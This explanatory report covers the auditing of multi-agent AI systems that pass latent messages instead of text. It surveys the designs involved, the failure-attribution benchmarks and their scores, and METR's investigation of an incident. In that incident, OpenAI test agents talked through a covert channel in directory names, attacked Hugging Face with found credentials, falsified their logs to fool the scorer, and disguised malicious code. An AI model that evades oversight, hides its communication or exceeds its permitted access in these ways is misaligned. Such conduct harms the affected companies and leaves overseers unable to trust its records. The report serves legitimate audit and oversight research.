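# Auditing AI agents that coordinate without text: lost transcripts, uncertain attribution and the evidence that can replace them

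## How agents coordinate without text, and what a transcript used to provide

A multi-agent system built on large language models splits a task among several copies of a model, or several different models, each with its own role. For example, one agent drafts a plan, another checks it for mistakes, and a third works out the answer. In most of these systems, the agents exchange ordinary written messages. The messages are meant for the next agent, but people read them too. Liu (2026) writes in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of alternatives to text, that the message trace "doubles as an audit log and a debugging surface".

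Since about 2023, researchers have been building systems in which language models communicate without text. One model passes another a block of its internal numbers, called a latent message, and the second model continues computing from it. The agent that produces the message is the sender, and the agent whose computation takes it in is the receiver. Skipping the text can save a good deal of time, because models generate text slowly, one small piece after another. But finding out later why the system gave a wrong or harmful answer becomes harder, because there is no dialogue to read.

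### One problem, two runs

Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, ran both kinds of system on the same school arithmetic problem. Thirty bees leave a hive in the first six hours of the day, 15 return in the next six, and 60 more leave in the six after that. Every bee still outside returns in the final six hours, and the task is to count the bees that return then. The answer is 75, which is the 15 still out from the first group plus the 60 that left later. Both runs used Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, as planner, critic, refiner and solver.

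With written messages, an observer gets four pieces of text. The planner's message divides the day into four periods. The critic's message contains a misreading in plain words: it takes the phrase "before that" to cover only the bees that left in the first period. The refiner's message turns the misreading into a rule, and the solver outputs 15. An investigator can point to the sentence that went wrong and to the agent that produced it. (Even here some doubt remains. The published planner message breaks off before it reaches a number, while the critic's message credits the plan with the figure 15, so the first slip may have come earlier. Zou and colleagues themselves blame the planner.)

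With latent messages, the observer gets the question, the four role prompts and the solver's final text, which reaches 75. The planner, critic and refiner produced no text. The solver's text still summarises "the refiner's plan", but nobody can look that plan up. The summary might accurately describe what the refiner passed on, or the solver might have made it up while solving the problem unaided, since it also had the question in writing.

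Zou and colleagues picked this example to show their method at its best, so it can't be used to estimate how often latent messages prevent a wrong answer. But it fairly represents what an observer can see in each case.

### Tokens, hidden states and caches

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token, the model looks up an embedding, a vector (an ordered list of numbers) that represents the token at the model's input. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, uses vectors of 1,024 numbers, and larger models use several thousand. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. A layer's output vector for one token position is the hidden state at that position and layer. It reflects the earlier tokens as well as the current one, because every layer has an attention step that mixes in information from earlier positions.

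Attention needs two more vectors for each position in each layer. The key determines how strongly later positions draw on this one, and the value is the information they draw. Keys and values for past tokens don't change as the text grows, so the software computes them once and stores them in the KV cache, which is the closest thing a language model has to a working memory of earlier text.

A run has two phases. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel and fills the cache. During decoding, it generates one token at a time. It multiplies the last hidden state $h_t$ by an output matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ and converts the result into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, $\text{softmax}(h_t W_{\text{out}})$. It then picks one token, appends it to the input and repeats these steps.

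When a model picks one token, it discards the rest of the probabilities, and most arguments for latent messages are based on this loss. Liu estimates that a single token carries at most 15 to 17 bits, while a hidden state has a raw capacity of more than 40,000 bits. This comparison somewhat overstates the hidden state's advantage, because raw capacity counts every digit, useful or not, and a written message has many tokens. Liu also warns that a larger message can hurt the receiver if the two models' internal representations aren't aligned.

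### Three designs

In LatentMAS, the framework behind the second bee run, all agents use the same model. The procedure for each agent goes like this:

1. The agent receives the question and its role prompt as text, and prefill turns them into a cache.
2. Instead of picking a token, the software takes the last layer's hidden state at the final position and feeds it back in as if it were the embedding of the next token. One such pass is a latent step. Zou and colleagues tried up to 80 steps per agent, and on three tasks accuracy peaked at around 40 to 80.
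3. The software copies the keys and values from every layer and places them in front of the next agent's own cache, layer by layer. The next agent attends to them as though they were the opening of its own prompt.
4. The last agent in the chain decodes an answer in text.

The second step needs a correction because hidden states from the top of the model have different statistics from the embeddings it was trained to take as input. Zou and colleagues multiply each hidden state $h$ by a fixed matrix $W_a$ to get the input vector $e = hW_a$. They choose $W_a$ so that $W_{\text{out}}W_a$ is as close as possible, up to a scaling factor, to $W_{\text{in}}$, the table of input embeddings. This is a least-squares problem with the approximate solution $W_a \approx W_{\text{out}}^{\dagger}W_{\text{in}}$, where $\dagger$ marks the pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the inverse when a matrix isn't square.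 They compute the matrix once per run, without any training. In their tests on three tasks, the correction raised accuracy by 2.3 to 5.3 per cent.

The third step transfers the cache for every position the sender processed, so the message contains the sender's role prompt and the question as well as the latent steps. The next agent's cache begins with those entries, and its own message passes them on. This offers a mundane explanation for the solver's remark about a refiner. The published solver prompt for arithmetic problems doesn't mention a refiner, but the refiner's role prompt is in the cache that the solver received. The remark therefore shows that some information passed between the agents, but that information could be as little as the name of the other agent's role.

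Zou and colleagues describe the transfer as lossless and prove that a receiver reading the sender's cache computes exactly what it would have computed if it had processed the sender's output directly, including the latent steps. This is because the same model would have produced the same keys and values. The proof covers only the handover, so it does not show whether the latent steps contained a sensible plan.

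*Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Interlat, a system that passes hidden states instead of a cache and trains the receiver to use them. The sender generates an ordinary written plan. Just before each token, the software saves the last layer's hidden state, so a plan of $L$ tokens yields $L$ vectors. An adapter, which is a small trained network, rescales and reinterprets the vectors. They then enter the receiver's input between two marker tokens, in place of the written plan.

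Training the receiver involves three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda_S \mathcal{L}_{\text{sep}} + \lambda_A \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$$

The first term rewards correct output. The second rewards the receiver for responding differently to the right message than to a message from another task, which discourages it from ignoring the channel. The second term alone would also reward odd outputs that differ for no good reason, so the third keeps the receiver's predictions close to those it would make from the written plan. Du and colleagues found that learning from hidden states alone was unstable, so during training they replaced a random share of the message, from none to all of it, with the embeddings of the plan's tokens.

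Interlat was tested on Alfworld, a simulated household that an agent navigates through text commands, with a limit of 20 steps per task. With Qwen2.5-7B as receiver, the success rate on familiar kinds of task was 70.5 per cent with latent messages, 64.3 per cent with the written plan instead and 62.1 per cent with no message. A model fine-tuned on full written plans, probably the fairer comparison, reached 67.1 per cent. On a benchmark of competition mathematics, that same baseline scored 38.4 to Interlat's 36.9.

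In the basic version of Interlat, the computation that produces the sender's message also produces a written plan, which an operator could log for auditors. Du and colleagues also trained a faster sender that writes no plan. It feeds its hidden states back into itself, much as LatentMAS does, to produce a message of as few as eight vectors, and they report that it cuts communication latency by up to a factor of 24.

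A third design connects models that differ in size or family. In Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, the sender and the receiver both read the same question and each fills its own cache. A trained network, the fuser, then combines the two. For layer $n$ of the receiver, with cache $C_n$, and the matching layer $G(n)$ of the sender, with cache $C^S_{G(n)}$, the new cache is

$$C_n + F_n\left(C_n,\; C^S_{G(n)}\right)$$

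where $F_n$ is the fuser for that layer. It projects the sender's entries into the receiver's format, weights them according to the input, and passes the result through a gate that training sets to open or closed for each layer. Matching the layers starts from the top of both models and works downwards. Because the two models may cut the same sentence into different tokens, the software also pairs up tokens by the text they cover. Fu and colleagues trained only the fusers, on 500,000 samples of general instruction data, and left both language models unchanged.

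The sender in this design outputs no tokens. In a test with two models of about half a billion parameters each, the text version took 1,596 milliseconds per question, with the sender generating an average of 80 tokens of analysis. The cache version took 445 milliseconds, including 90 to fuse the caches. The receiver alone took 308 milliseconds.

The three designs leave the message in different places. In LatentMAS the sender's entries occupy their own positions at the front of the receiver's cache, and in Interlat they sit between two markers, so a stored copy of the receiver's input still shows the boundary between the message and the rest. Cache-to-Cache adds the sender's contribution to the receiver's own values, so the fused cache alone doesn't show which part came from which agent. Separating them later requires keeping at least one of the original caches.

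### Earlier continuous channels

The idea dates from about 2016, when Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus introduced CommNet in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*. Each CommNet agent receives the average of the other agents' hidden vectors, and training determines what those vectors mean. In a game where five agents drawn from a pool of 500 each had to pull a different lever, CommNet trained by reinforcement scored 0.94 out of 1, against 0.59 for agents that couldn't communicate. Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used real-valued messages only while training their system, DIAL. In operation, the software reduced each value to a zero or a one, so an observer could at least have logged a finite code. Sukhbaatar and colleagues already treated their agents as parts of one larger model, and the survey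 *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) says more generally that continuous communication turns a multi-agent system into a single large network. Pham, Liu and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to language models in *Let Models Speak Ciphers*, which introduced a debate method called CIPHER. At each step, a CIPHER agent sends the average of all token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities. People can still read the messages roughly by looking up the nearest token to each vector, but the lookup discards the alternatives that the average was meant to preserve. Pham and colleagues didn't consider readability essential, writing that "we do not necessarily need to understand the intermediate debates amongst LLMs". LatentMAS and its contemporaries dropped the lookup too.

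### What developers hope to gain

Most of the appeal is speed and cost. Zou and colleagues claim that LatentMAS produces 70.8 to 83.7 per cent fewer output tokens than the equivalent text system and runs 4 to 4.3 times faster, on average over nine benchmarks. Their results on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, give a sense of scale. With Qwen3-8B, the chain of four text agents generated 38,596 tokens and took 2,808 seconds. The latent version generated 8,953 tokens and took 688 seconds. (A single agent took only 421, so the saving is relative to a slow way of working.)

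LatentMAS's headline accuracy gain of 14.6 per cent is relative to a single model. Against text-based agents, the average gain is 2.8 per cent for agents in a chain and 4.6 per cent for specialist agents that report to a summariser, and the text system scores slightly higher on some benchmarks. On AIME 2024 with Qwen3-8B, the latent agents solved one more problem out of 30 than the text agents. The gain over a single model may not come from the messages, since the extra agents also bring role prompts and extra computation.

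Zou and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for a much larger number. Suppose a hidden state with $d$ dimensions is built from $d$ independent features, each of which can be absent, positive or negative. Then one latent step can take $3^d$ different values. Matching that with tokens from a vocabulary of size $V$ requires at least $d \log 3 / \log V$ tokens, or about 471 for Qwen3-14B. The arithmetic is right, but it counts the states a vector could take under that assumption. Only experiments can show whether a model puts 471 tokens' worth of useful content into a latent step, and the measured speed-ups are far smaller.

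Under Liu's condition, latent messages are worthwhile only if agents save more time by not generating and reading text than they spend preparing the transfer, moving the data, translating the message for the receiver, and inserting it. The time to move the data is the message size divided by the bandwidth between the machines. On one processor, the transfer takes almost no time, but across a slow network, text can still be faster when the prompt is short. This suggests that latent messages will first be worth using between agents that one operator runs together on the same hardware, which is also where outsiders can observe the least.

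### Four jobs of a transcript

A transcript is the ordered text record of which agent said what to which. Investigators tend to treat it as one thing, but it does four separate jobs:

- **Readable content.** A person can read what the sender passed on, and quote it.
- **A named sender and a time.** Each message has an author and a place in the order of events.
- **Completeness.** The receiver got the recorded words and nothing else from the sender.
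- **Replay.** Someone can give the receiver the same message again, or an edited one, and compare the results.

The table shows what happens to each when a latent message replaces text. "Discarded" describes the ordinary case, where the software frees the memory once the run ends.

| Job | Latent message, discarded | Latent message, stored in full |
|---|---|---|
| Readable content | Lost | Still lost, unless a decoder works |
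| Named sender and time | Only as good as the log of model calls | Returns, if the store also holds sender, session and order |
| Completeness | Lost | Returns for the channel itself |
| Replay | Only by running the sender again | Returns |

Storing the latent messages solves more problems than one might expect, but it doesn't make them readable, which is the main reason most people want a transcript. Zou and colleagues offer a partial remedy called debug mode, in which each agent generates a text response alongside its latent steps, from the same context, but passes only the latent steps to the next agent. They checked 100 arithmetic problems by hand and found that the debug text was correct in 77 of the 80 cases where the final answer was right, and faulty in 18 of the 20 where it was wrong. This suggests the text can help with debugging, but it is a second output from the same context,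 not a translation of the message. A hard problem could cause errors in both outputs independently and produce the same agreement, so an investigator can't quote debug text as what the sender passed on.

The sender's name and the time of each message depend on the harness, the software around the channel that decides which agent runs when. The harness can record that the planner ran first and the critic second, whatever form the messages take. But the numbers in a message don't identify the agent that produced them, and in LatentMAS a late message includes the entries of every earlier agent. A useful log would therefore have to record which positions came from which agent. To make research reproducible, Liu wants authors to report much of what an auditor would need: the exact model version, the layers and phase the message came from, its shape and numerical precision, and the cache positions.

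Completeness is the function of a transcript that people are most likely to overlook, because text provides it automatically. If one agent sends another only a paragraph, that paragraph contains everything that was passed on. A cache can also carry information from text whose own entries have been deleted, as an experiment by Fu and colleagues shows. They gave a model some worked examples followed by a question, then deleted the cache entries for the examples and kept only those for the question. Accuracy was 62.3 per cent, compared with 58.4 per cent when the model had never processed the examples and 63.4 per cent when it kept their entries. Most of the benefit survived the deletion because the examples had already altered the entries for the question. A log that labelled the remaining entries "the question" would identify the right words but miss the information from the examples. Liu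 lists a related engineering failure, in which stale data from another session gets into a cache and affects later output without leaving a readable trace. Storing the complete message preserves everything that was passed on, even if nobody can yet interpret the numbers.

An operator could sometimes recompute a discarded message. In LatentMAS, sampling begins only when the last agent decodes, so the text prompts, the exact model weights and the number of latent steps are enough to reproduce a message, apart from small numerical differences between machines. The same holds for Cache-to-Cache, where the sender only reads the question. The basic version of Interlat also requires the written plan, because the sender sampled it. Replay is harder when agents read web pages or call tools, since the log must include every such input too. Storing the messages takes disk space but avoids this problem.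 It also allows experiments that can't be done by rerunning the sender, such as giving the receiver a message from a different problem.

### How far the practice has spread

For now, the published work on latent messages uses models with open weights. Liu searched three academic repositories up to 15 July 2026 and compared 18 representative works. The work depends on open weights because the method requires reading numbers out of one model's interior and writing them into another's. A company can do this with a closed model it runs, but its customers can't do it through a text interface.

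The models in the three designs above range from about half a billion to 14 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards, and the tasks are mostly school mathematics, multiple-choice questions, short programs and simulated chores. Du and colleagues deliberately left out tools, document retrieval and debates over several rounds. Some of this work has now been peer reviewed. LatentMAS appeared in the proceedings of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, and Interlat in those of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026. In the published version, Du and colleagues still describe Interlat as a "feasibility study".

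Commercial services store and reuse KV caches to save computation, which is easy to confuse with using caches to pass information between agents. When many requests to one model begin with the same instructions or document, the serving software keeps the cache for that shared opening and skips the repeated prefill. The text behind the cache still exists, and the model would have computed the same keys and values from it anyway, so this reuse doesn't give one agent a private way to inform another. Fu and colleagues distinguish reusing a cache for efficiency from using it to transfer meaning between models. Liu makes much the same distinction and treats a few systems that share caches across agent workflows as borderline cases.

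For an auditor, the practical test is whether everything in the cache corresponds to some text. A shared prefix passes this test, but a LatentMAS cache fails because only the prompts exist as text and the latent steps were never written down. Both can run on the same software. Zou and colleagues pass their messages through the standard cache input of a widely used software library, and they also built a version on vLLM, a popular serving engine. A company that already moves caches between its own models for efficiency would therefore need few new components to send messages in them. Liu's survey counts published methods, so it wouldn't include a company that did this privately.

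## What investigators can and cannot learn from written transcripts

How much an auditor loses when latent messages replace text depends on how useful the text was. Researchers have measured this on failed runs of text-based systems by checking how often an analyst with the log can identify the agent and the step at fault. Investigators have also worked through the messages of more than a thousand agents after a real incident. In both settings the text helped considerably but left many questions unanswered.

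### The agent and the step at fault

In the benchmarks, this task is called failure attribution. The analyst, now usually a language model, gets the log of a failed run and must name one agent and one step. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Individual Intelligence* that this is hard because a small error, such as an invented fact or a misrouted message, passes from agent to agent and sets off further errors that hide the first one.

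Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, give a formal definition of the step at fault. Write $\mathcal{T}_{\le t}$ for the run up to step $t$, $\mathcal{C}(\mathcal{T}_{\le t})$ for all the ways the system could continue from there, and $\Omega$ for the outcome, where 0 means failure. The decisive step is

$$t^* = \min\{\,t : \Omega(\mathcal{T}_{\le t} \oplus \mathcal{T}') = 0 \ \text{ for every } \ \mathcal{T}' \in \mathcal{C}(\mathcal{T}_{\le t})\,\}$$

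where $\oplus$ joins the two parts of the run. In words, it is the earliest step after which nothing the system could do would rescue the task. The responsible agent is whichever one acted at that step.

Nobody can check this condition in full. Language models sample their output, so there are far too many possible continuations to try, and almost any run might still succeed by chance. In practice, human experts read the log and decide. Chen and colleagues also add a rule about roles. If one agent invents a fact and, two steps later, a verifier whose job is to catch such errors lets it through, they blame the verifier, because the run was still recoverable until then.

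*Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) words the task differently, as finding the agent and step that first derailed the run. In this example, that would more naturally be the agent that invented the fact. Both answers are based on the same events in the same log, so a score on one of these benchmarks partly measures whether the analyst follows the labellers' convention.

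### Scores on Who&When

The standard benchmark is Who&When, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs, and experts labelled each with one responsible agent and one decisive step. In 126 of the runs, software had assembled the team of agents for the task. The other 58 come from a hand-designed system and are longer, averaging 28.8 model calls compared with 9.6 for the first group. The logs contain what each agent wrote but not what it received.

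Early methods gave a language model the log, whole or in pieces, and asked it to identify the agent and step at fault. Chen and colleagues cite first results in which these methods correctly identified the agent 51.1 to 54.3 per cent of the time and the step 12.5 to 13.5 per cent of the time. A random guess would find the right step about one time in ten in a ten-step log and one time in 29 in a 29-step log, so the early step scores were not far above chance.

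Scores have risen a lot since then. The method that Bakish and colleagues published in August 2026 found the right step in 55.2 per cent of the shorter logs when it used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. It works in two stages. In the first, one model turns the log into a graph, in which each node is an action and some links mark where a later action reused something faulty from an earlier one. A critic then checks the graph against the log. In the second stage, another model starts from a suspicious node and follows the links backwards, moving the blame to an earlier node only if the original log confirms that the error came from there.

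CHIEF reorganises the log of a failed task into a hierarchy of causes before assigning blame. FAMAS reruns the task many times and compares the runs, so it needs a working copy of the system as well as a log.

| Logs | Analyst knows the correct answer | Best agent score | Best step score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software-assembled teams | No | 71.2% (Bakish and colleagues) | 55.2% (Bakish and colleagues) |
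| Hand-designed system | No | 72.4% (CHIEF) | 29.3% (several methods tie) |
| Software-assembled teams | Yes | 76.8% (CHIEF) | 52.0% (CHIEF; Bakish and colleagues) |
| Hand-designed system | Yes | 77.6% (CHIEF) | 41.4% (FAMAS) |

The differences between the leading methods are too small to rank them with much confidence. Among the shorter logs, Bakish and colleagues found the right step in 69, and the previous best method found it in 65. Elsewhere in the paper, they treat a difference of up to four logs as noise. They also report that 84 per cent of their answers fell within three steps of the right one, but that seven-step window covers most of a ten-step log.

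The gap between short and long logs is much larger and more informative. On the hand-designed system, several quite different methods got stuck at exactly 29.3 per cent, or 17 of 58 runs.

Presentation also matters more than one might expect. When Bakish and colleagues grouped consecutive steps by the same agent, without adding any information, the step score of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, rose from 20.6 to 48.4 per cent. Opus 5 gained only 2.4 points from the same change, because it already scored 46.4 per cent on the raw log. So the evidence was in the text all along, and the older model failed to find it. (Who&When has been public since 2025, so newer models may also have met some of its logs in training.)

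### What a log of outputs leaves out

A log can contain every word the agents wrote and still omit the cause of a failure. Chen and colleagues reviewed the 184 cases in Who&When and judged that in at least 21 per cent of them, nobody could reliably attribute the failure from the outputs alone. An agent that ignores a warning can write exactly the same thing as one that never received it, so an investigator needs to know what input each agent received to tell them apart.

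Chen and colleagues built a benchmark, TraceElephant, to measure the effect. They placed a small program between the agents and the language model to record every request and response. For each step, the log holds the complete input, including the role prompt, the earlier messages visible to the agent and any tool results. They collected 380 runs from three systems, and 220 of those runs failed. Two of the systems are teams of agents. The third is a single software-engineering agent with separate modules for planning and tool use, so the analyst has to name the module responsible for the failure.

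With the full record, the best method that only reads logs identified the right agent in 65.9 per cent of failures and the right step in 30.3 per cent. With outputs alone, those scores fell to 54 and 17 per cent. Chen and colleagues describe the step-level difference as a 76 per cent improvement, which is a relative figure equivalent to 13 percentage points. Most of the difference comes from the inputs, since removing only those lowered the step score to 19 per cent. A text log of a latent system lacks the messages that agents receive as inputs from one another. It therefore contains less information than the outputs-only logs in this experiment, which include everything the agents wrote to one another.

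TraceElephant also lets the analyst rerun the system. The method selects a few candidate steps, restarts the run from each and checks what happens when that step is changed. This raised the step score from 30.3 to 33.3 per cent, about seven more runs out of 220, but hardly changed the agent score. Chen and colleagues tried only simple replays of single steps, so more thorough experiments might help more.

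Magentic-One, one of the three systems, has an orchestrator that plans the work and hands it to specialists. Most of its failures begin in the early steps, where mistakes are hardest to find. Even with the full record, the analyst found the decisive step only 8 per cent of the time when it fell in the first third of a run, compared with 52 per cent when it fell in the last third. This is probably because a bad plan looks reasonable until something later breaks, whereas a late mistake tends to leave a visible contradiction or an error message.

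Findings differ on how much it helps the analyst to know the correct answer to the task. In TraceElephant, scores fell for every system and method when the analyst didn't have the answer, and the best log-reading method dropped from 30.3 to 26.1 per cent at step level. On Who&When, Bakish and colleagues found no consistent benefit from having it. Auditors of deployed systems often won't have the answer, so scores obtained without it are probably more realistic.

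### One failure, several defensible answers

All these scores assume that each failure has one correct attribution. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) argues that many failures have several. In one of its examples, an analyst who expects the agents to start with a web search puts the mistake at one step, and an analyst who also accepts starting with code puts it at another. The paper proposes outputting a set of pairs, $\{(t_k, r_k)\}$, where each step $t_k$ comes with a reason $r_k$ for considering it a cause of the failure.

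To test the idea, three experts with at least five years' experience in AI engineering independently reviewed 289 logs. They marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure, gave a reason, and described what the agent should have done. The work took about 346 hours in total. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2 per cent, two marked 27.8 per cent, and only one marked 56.1 per cent.

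This is strong evidence that experts disagree, but it may overstate how much they disagree about the main cause. The experts could mark as many steps as they liked, so a strict reader would mark more than a lenient one even if both thought the same step was the main cause. The annotators for TraceElephant used a tighter definition and had to choose one step. Before they discussed any cases, their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A shared definition seems to remove much of the disagreement, though far from all of it.

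In and colleagues go further and claim that language models have a poor reputation at this task mainly because the benchmarks accept only one answer. They asked each model several times, ranked the steps by how often it blamed them, and compared the ranking with the experts'. Their measure runs from 0 to 1 and gives most credit for placing widely agreed steps near the top. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the longer logs, against 0.13 for a random ranking, and 0.79 on the shorter ones, against 0.31. The models clearly do much better than chance. But the measure gives partial credit where Who&When gives none, and a model can rank the plausible steps quite well and still pick the wrong one, so these results can't show that the low exact scores were an artefact.

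Better records wouldn't settle the disagreement over how to assign blame, such as whether a verifier is responsible for errors it failed to catch. Auditors who blame one agent therefore need to state the standard they applied.

### The Hugging Face investigation

The benchmark logs are short and come from runs already known to have failed. Investigators had a much harder job after a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that studies the abilities and behaviour of AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings.

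The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must exploit a specified weakness in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI intended them to work in isolation, but they shared a store of software packages. Any agent could create directories in the store's cache, so the agents used directory names as messages. Roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way within a week, and about 700 of those agents took part in the attack.

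METR had two kinds of record. One was a copy of the message board. The other was about 1,300 logs of individual agents, which contained each agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works out what to do. (METR calls these logs transcripts. They are called run logs here, to keep them apart from the messages between agents.)

METR could establish from the records who wrote what. It had an AI agent search the run logs for the authors of 100 randomly sampled messages. The agent found the exact action behind 93 and linked six more to an agent without finding the action. (The rows of METR's table add up to 101, so one of the counts is slightly off.) METR could also reconstruct the order of events. One agent set up the board on the evening of 8 July. On the 10th, another found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posted them. On the 11th, the same agent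 found that it could make the company's server leak data by uploading a malicious dataset. Hundreds of others joined in, and by the afternoon one of them was running its own code on Hugging Face's servers.

METR could also describe how the agents divided the work. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Others acted as recruiters, persuading agents whose budgets were nearly spent to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own tasks.

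The messages alone would have supported much less of this. METR needed the run logs to identify authors and the chains of thought to say why the agents acted. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, and their reasoning suggests that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Chris Painter, who helps lead METR, told CNN that he worries about losing this kind of evidence, and that a future investigator might find "it'll all just be numbers everywhere" (Eadicicco, 2026, *What happens if AI agents start speaking their own language?*). Messages sent through a latent channel are already numbers rather than text.

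#### What stayed uncertain

The first difficulty was knowing whether the records were complete. OpenAI initially supplied about 285 run logs, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR noticed the problem when it sampled 15 messages about the attack and could find the authors of only three. OpenAI then ran a larger check and estimated that the set covered roughly 30 per cent of the agents' activity. The final set came from a simple search for any agent that had used the board. METR estimates that it covers a little over 90 per cent of the activity there. The rest is missing because some logs break off early and others lost parts when the agents' containers were reset. The agents also sent a small amount of communication through other channels.

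The agents had also falsified some of the logs. They expected the scorer to read their logs, so they developed ways to make a log show one command while a different one ran. In one test, the log shows a command that should have printed "REAL", but the output is "SPOOFTEST". METR found clear evidence of such falsification in at least 96 run logs, or about 7 per cent. Every case it found was a small and obvious trial, and METR says it can't rule out more skilful falsification, which would be harder to see.

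Some of the text was hard to understand because the messages were long strings of capitals and abbreviations, full of terms that the agents had coined. For two of its three visits, METR thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, when it was part of the name of the agent that founded the board and of its successor. METR writes that it doesn't know what two other phrases mean, one about binding a "forge" and one about evaluating an "expected leak".

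Many run logs were millions of tokens long, so METR left most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident. These assistants made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. They also tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. When one agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, the assistant's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR saw no sign that the assistants were lying deliberately but isn't confident that it would have noticed.

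Investigators couldn't determine some causes from the record of what happened. METR thinks the agents together reached several milestones that they probably couldn't have reached alone, but says it would need further experiments to be sure. It couldn't run them on the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated that model after the incident. METR also doesn't know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment around the start of 12 July.

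These findings come from a short investigation on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI chose the dates in scope and could redact what METR published, although METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where it notes otherwise. Even so, METR had a full copy of the messages and over a thousand run logs, far more than most auditors can expect to get.

### When the agents' language drifts

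Agents have also developed private jargon outside the message-board incident. In September 2026, Emergence, a laboratory in New York, published a study of agents that lived together in simulated communities and gradually developed their own dialects, though nobody had asked them to invent a language. According to The Insider, a Russian news site that examined the laboratory's full report, Emergence created eight virtual worlds with ten agents in each. Seven worlds used models from a single developer, and one mixed several. The agents managed resources, built tools, talked and voted on common decisions, in most worlds for 16 days.

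Emergence rated 40 per cent of the messages in the Gemini world as unintelligible, 35 per cent in the OpenAI world and 30 per cent in the Claude world. One Claude agent wrote that a paper had eaten three cold hands and grown more honest each time. "Cold hands" was the agents' term for independent reviewers, so the message probably meant that the paper had improved over three rounds of review. Agents in the Mistral world repeated the phrase "ledger remembers who" almost 5,000 times, as a reminder that a shared record of past conduct would affect how others judged them.

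Language models rated the messages, so the percentages don't measure how many a human reader would fail to understand. Emergence instructed the raters to decide whether an observer with technical training could recover a message's general meaning. A model might understand jargon that would baffle a person, or fail to understand a phrase that a person could work out from earlier messages. Each figure also seems to come from one world, so the ranking may reflect that community's history as much as the model being ranked. It would help to know how the same raters would score a human engineering team's internal chat. Emergence isn't disinterested either, since it builds agents and the software that coordinates them for businesses, as Tech Monitor notes.

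The laboratory cautions that shared jargon doesn't show an intention to hide anything. Groups that work together tend to abbreviate, and a controlled experiment is a better way to find out when this happens and how far it goes. GlossoGen, an open-source platform that Elias Stengel-Eskin, Simon Kirby and their collaborators released in the same month, is designed for such experiments. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) describes one of its scenarios, in which a stranger must treat a sick alien by following instructions from a distant doctor. Only the stranger can see the symptoms, only the doctor knows the medicine, and the patient gets worse the longer they talk. The pair face the same task repeatedly, which gives them a reason to develop shorthand. By default, the agents can't run code or reach anything outside the simulation, so researchers can repeat a run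 and change one condition at a time. They can also bring in new agents to study how a language passes to them.

Drifting text is still far easier to work with than a latent message. Somebody worked out what "cold hands" meant, presumably from how the agents used the phrase elsewhere, and anyone with the log can count how often a formula occurs. The transcript's other three uses don't require the reader to understand the words.

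The private reasoning that METR relied on may also become less useful. Eadicicco reports that OpenAI found its monitors would be less likely to catch undesirable behaviour in the chain of thought of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, than in older models' reasoning. Astra could also do more without writing any reasoning down.

### What a substitute has to match

Analysts with complete text logs name the wrong agent in about a third of the failures in TraceElephant, and the wrong step in more than two thirds. It would therefore be unfair to reject a method for auditing latent messages because it sometimes blames the wrong agent. A method that did as well on latent messages could replace transcripts for attributing failures, provided that the failures were equally hard and guessing was equally unlikely to succeed. In a chain of only four agents, a random guess names the right one a quarter of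 the time.

Text sets a much higher standard for other parts of the work, such as attribution. METR linked 99 of 100 sampled messages to an agent, even though the agents had chosen their own names and tried to falsify their logs. If the operator of a latent system can't tell which agent produced a stored message, the system falls well short of that standard, even if its numbers can be decoded well.

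## Why continuous messages are hard to read and to attribute: the theory

Better tools may make latent messages easier to interpret, but part of the difficulty comes from how the models compute. Small examples can show why a text channel gives auditors a guarantee that a latent channel doesn't. They also show why an auditor can't tell what a message means from its numbers alone, or who is responsible for its content from its place in the cache.

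### What a text channel guarantees

When one agent sends another a written message, the software passes on a list of tokens. The receiver looks up its own embeddings for those tokens and computes everything else from scratch. *KVMARK* (2026), a proposal for protecting caches against tampering, notes that sending text discards the sender's internal representations entirely.

Write $X$ for the receiver's own prompt, $T$ for the tokens it receives, $S$ for everything on the sender's side that the receiver can't see, and $\hat{A}$ for the receiver's output. Then $\hat{A} = f(X, T, \varepsilon)$, where $f$ is the receiving model and $\varepsilon$ stands for the random choices it makes while sampling. Those choices have nothing to do with the sender, so

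$$\hat{A} \perp S \mid (X, T)$$

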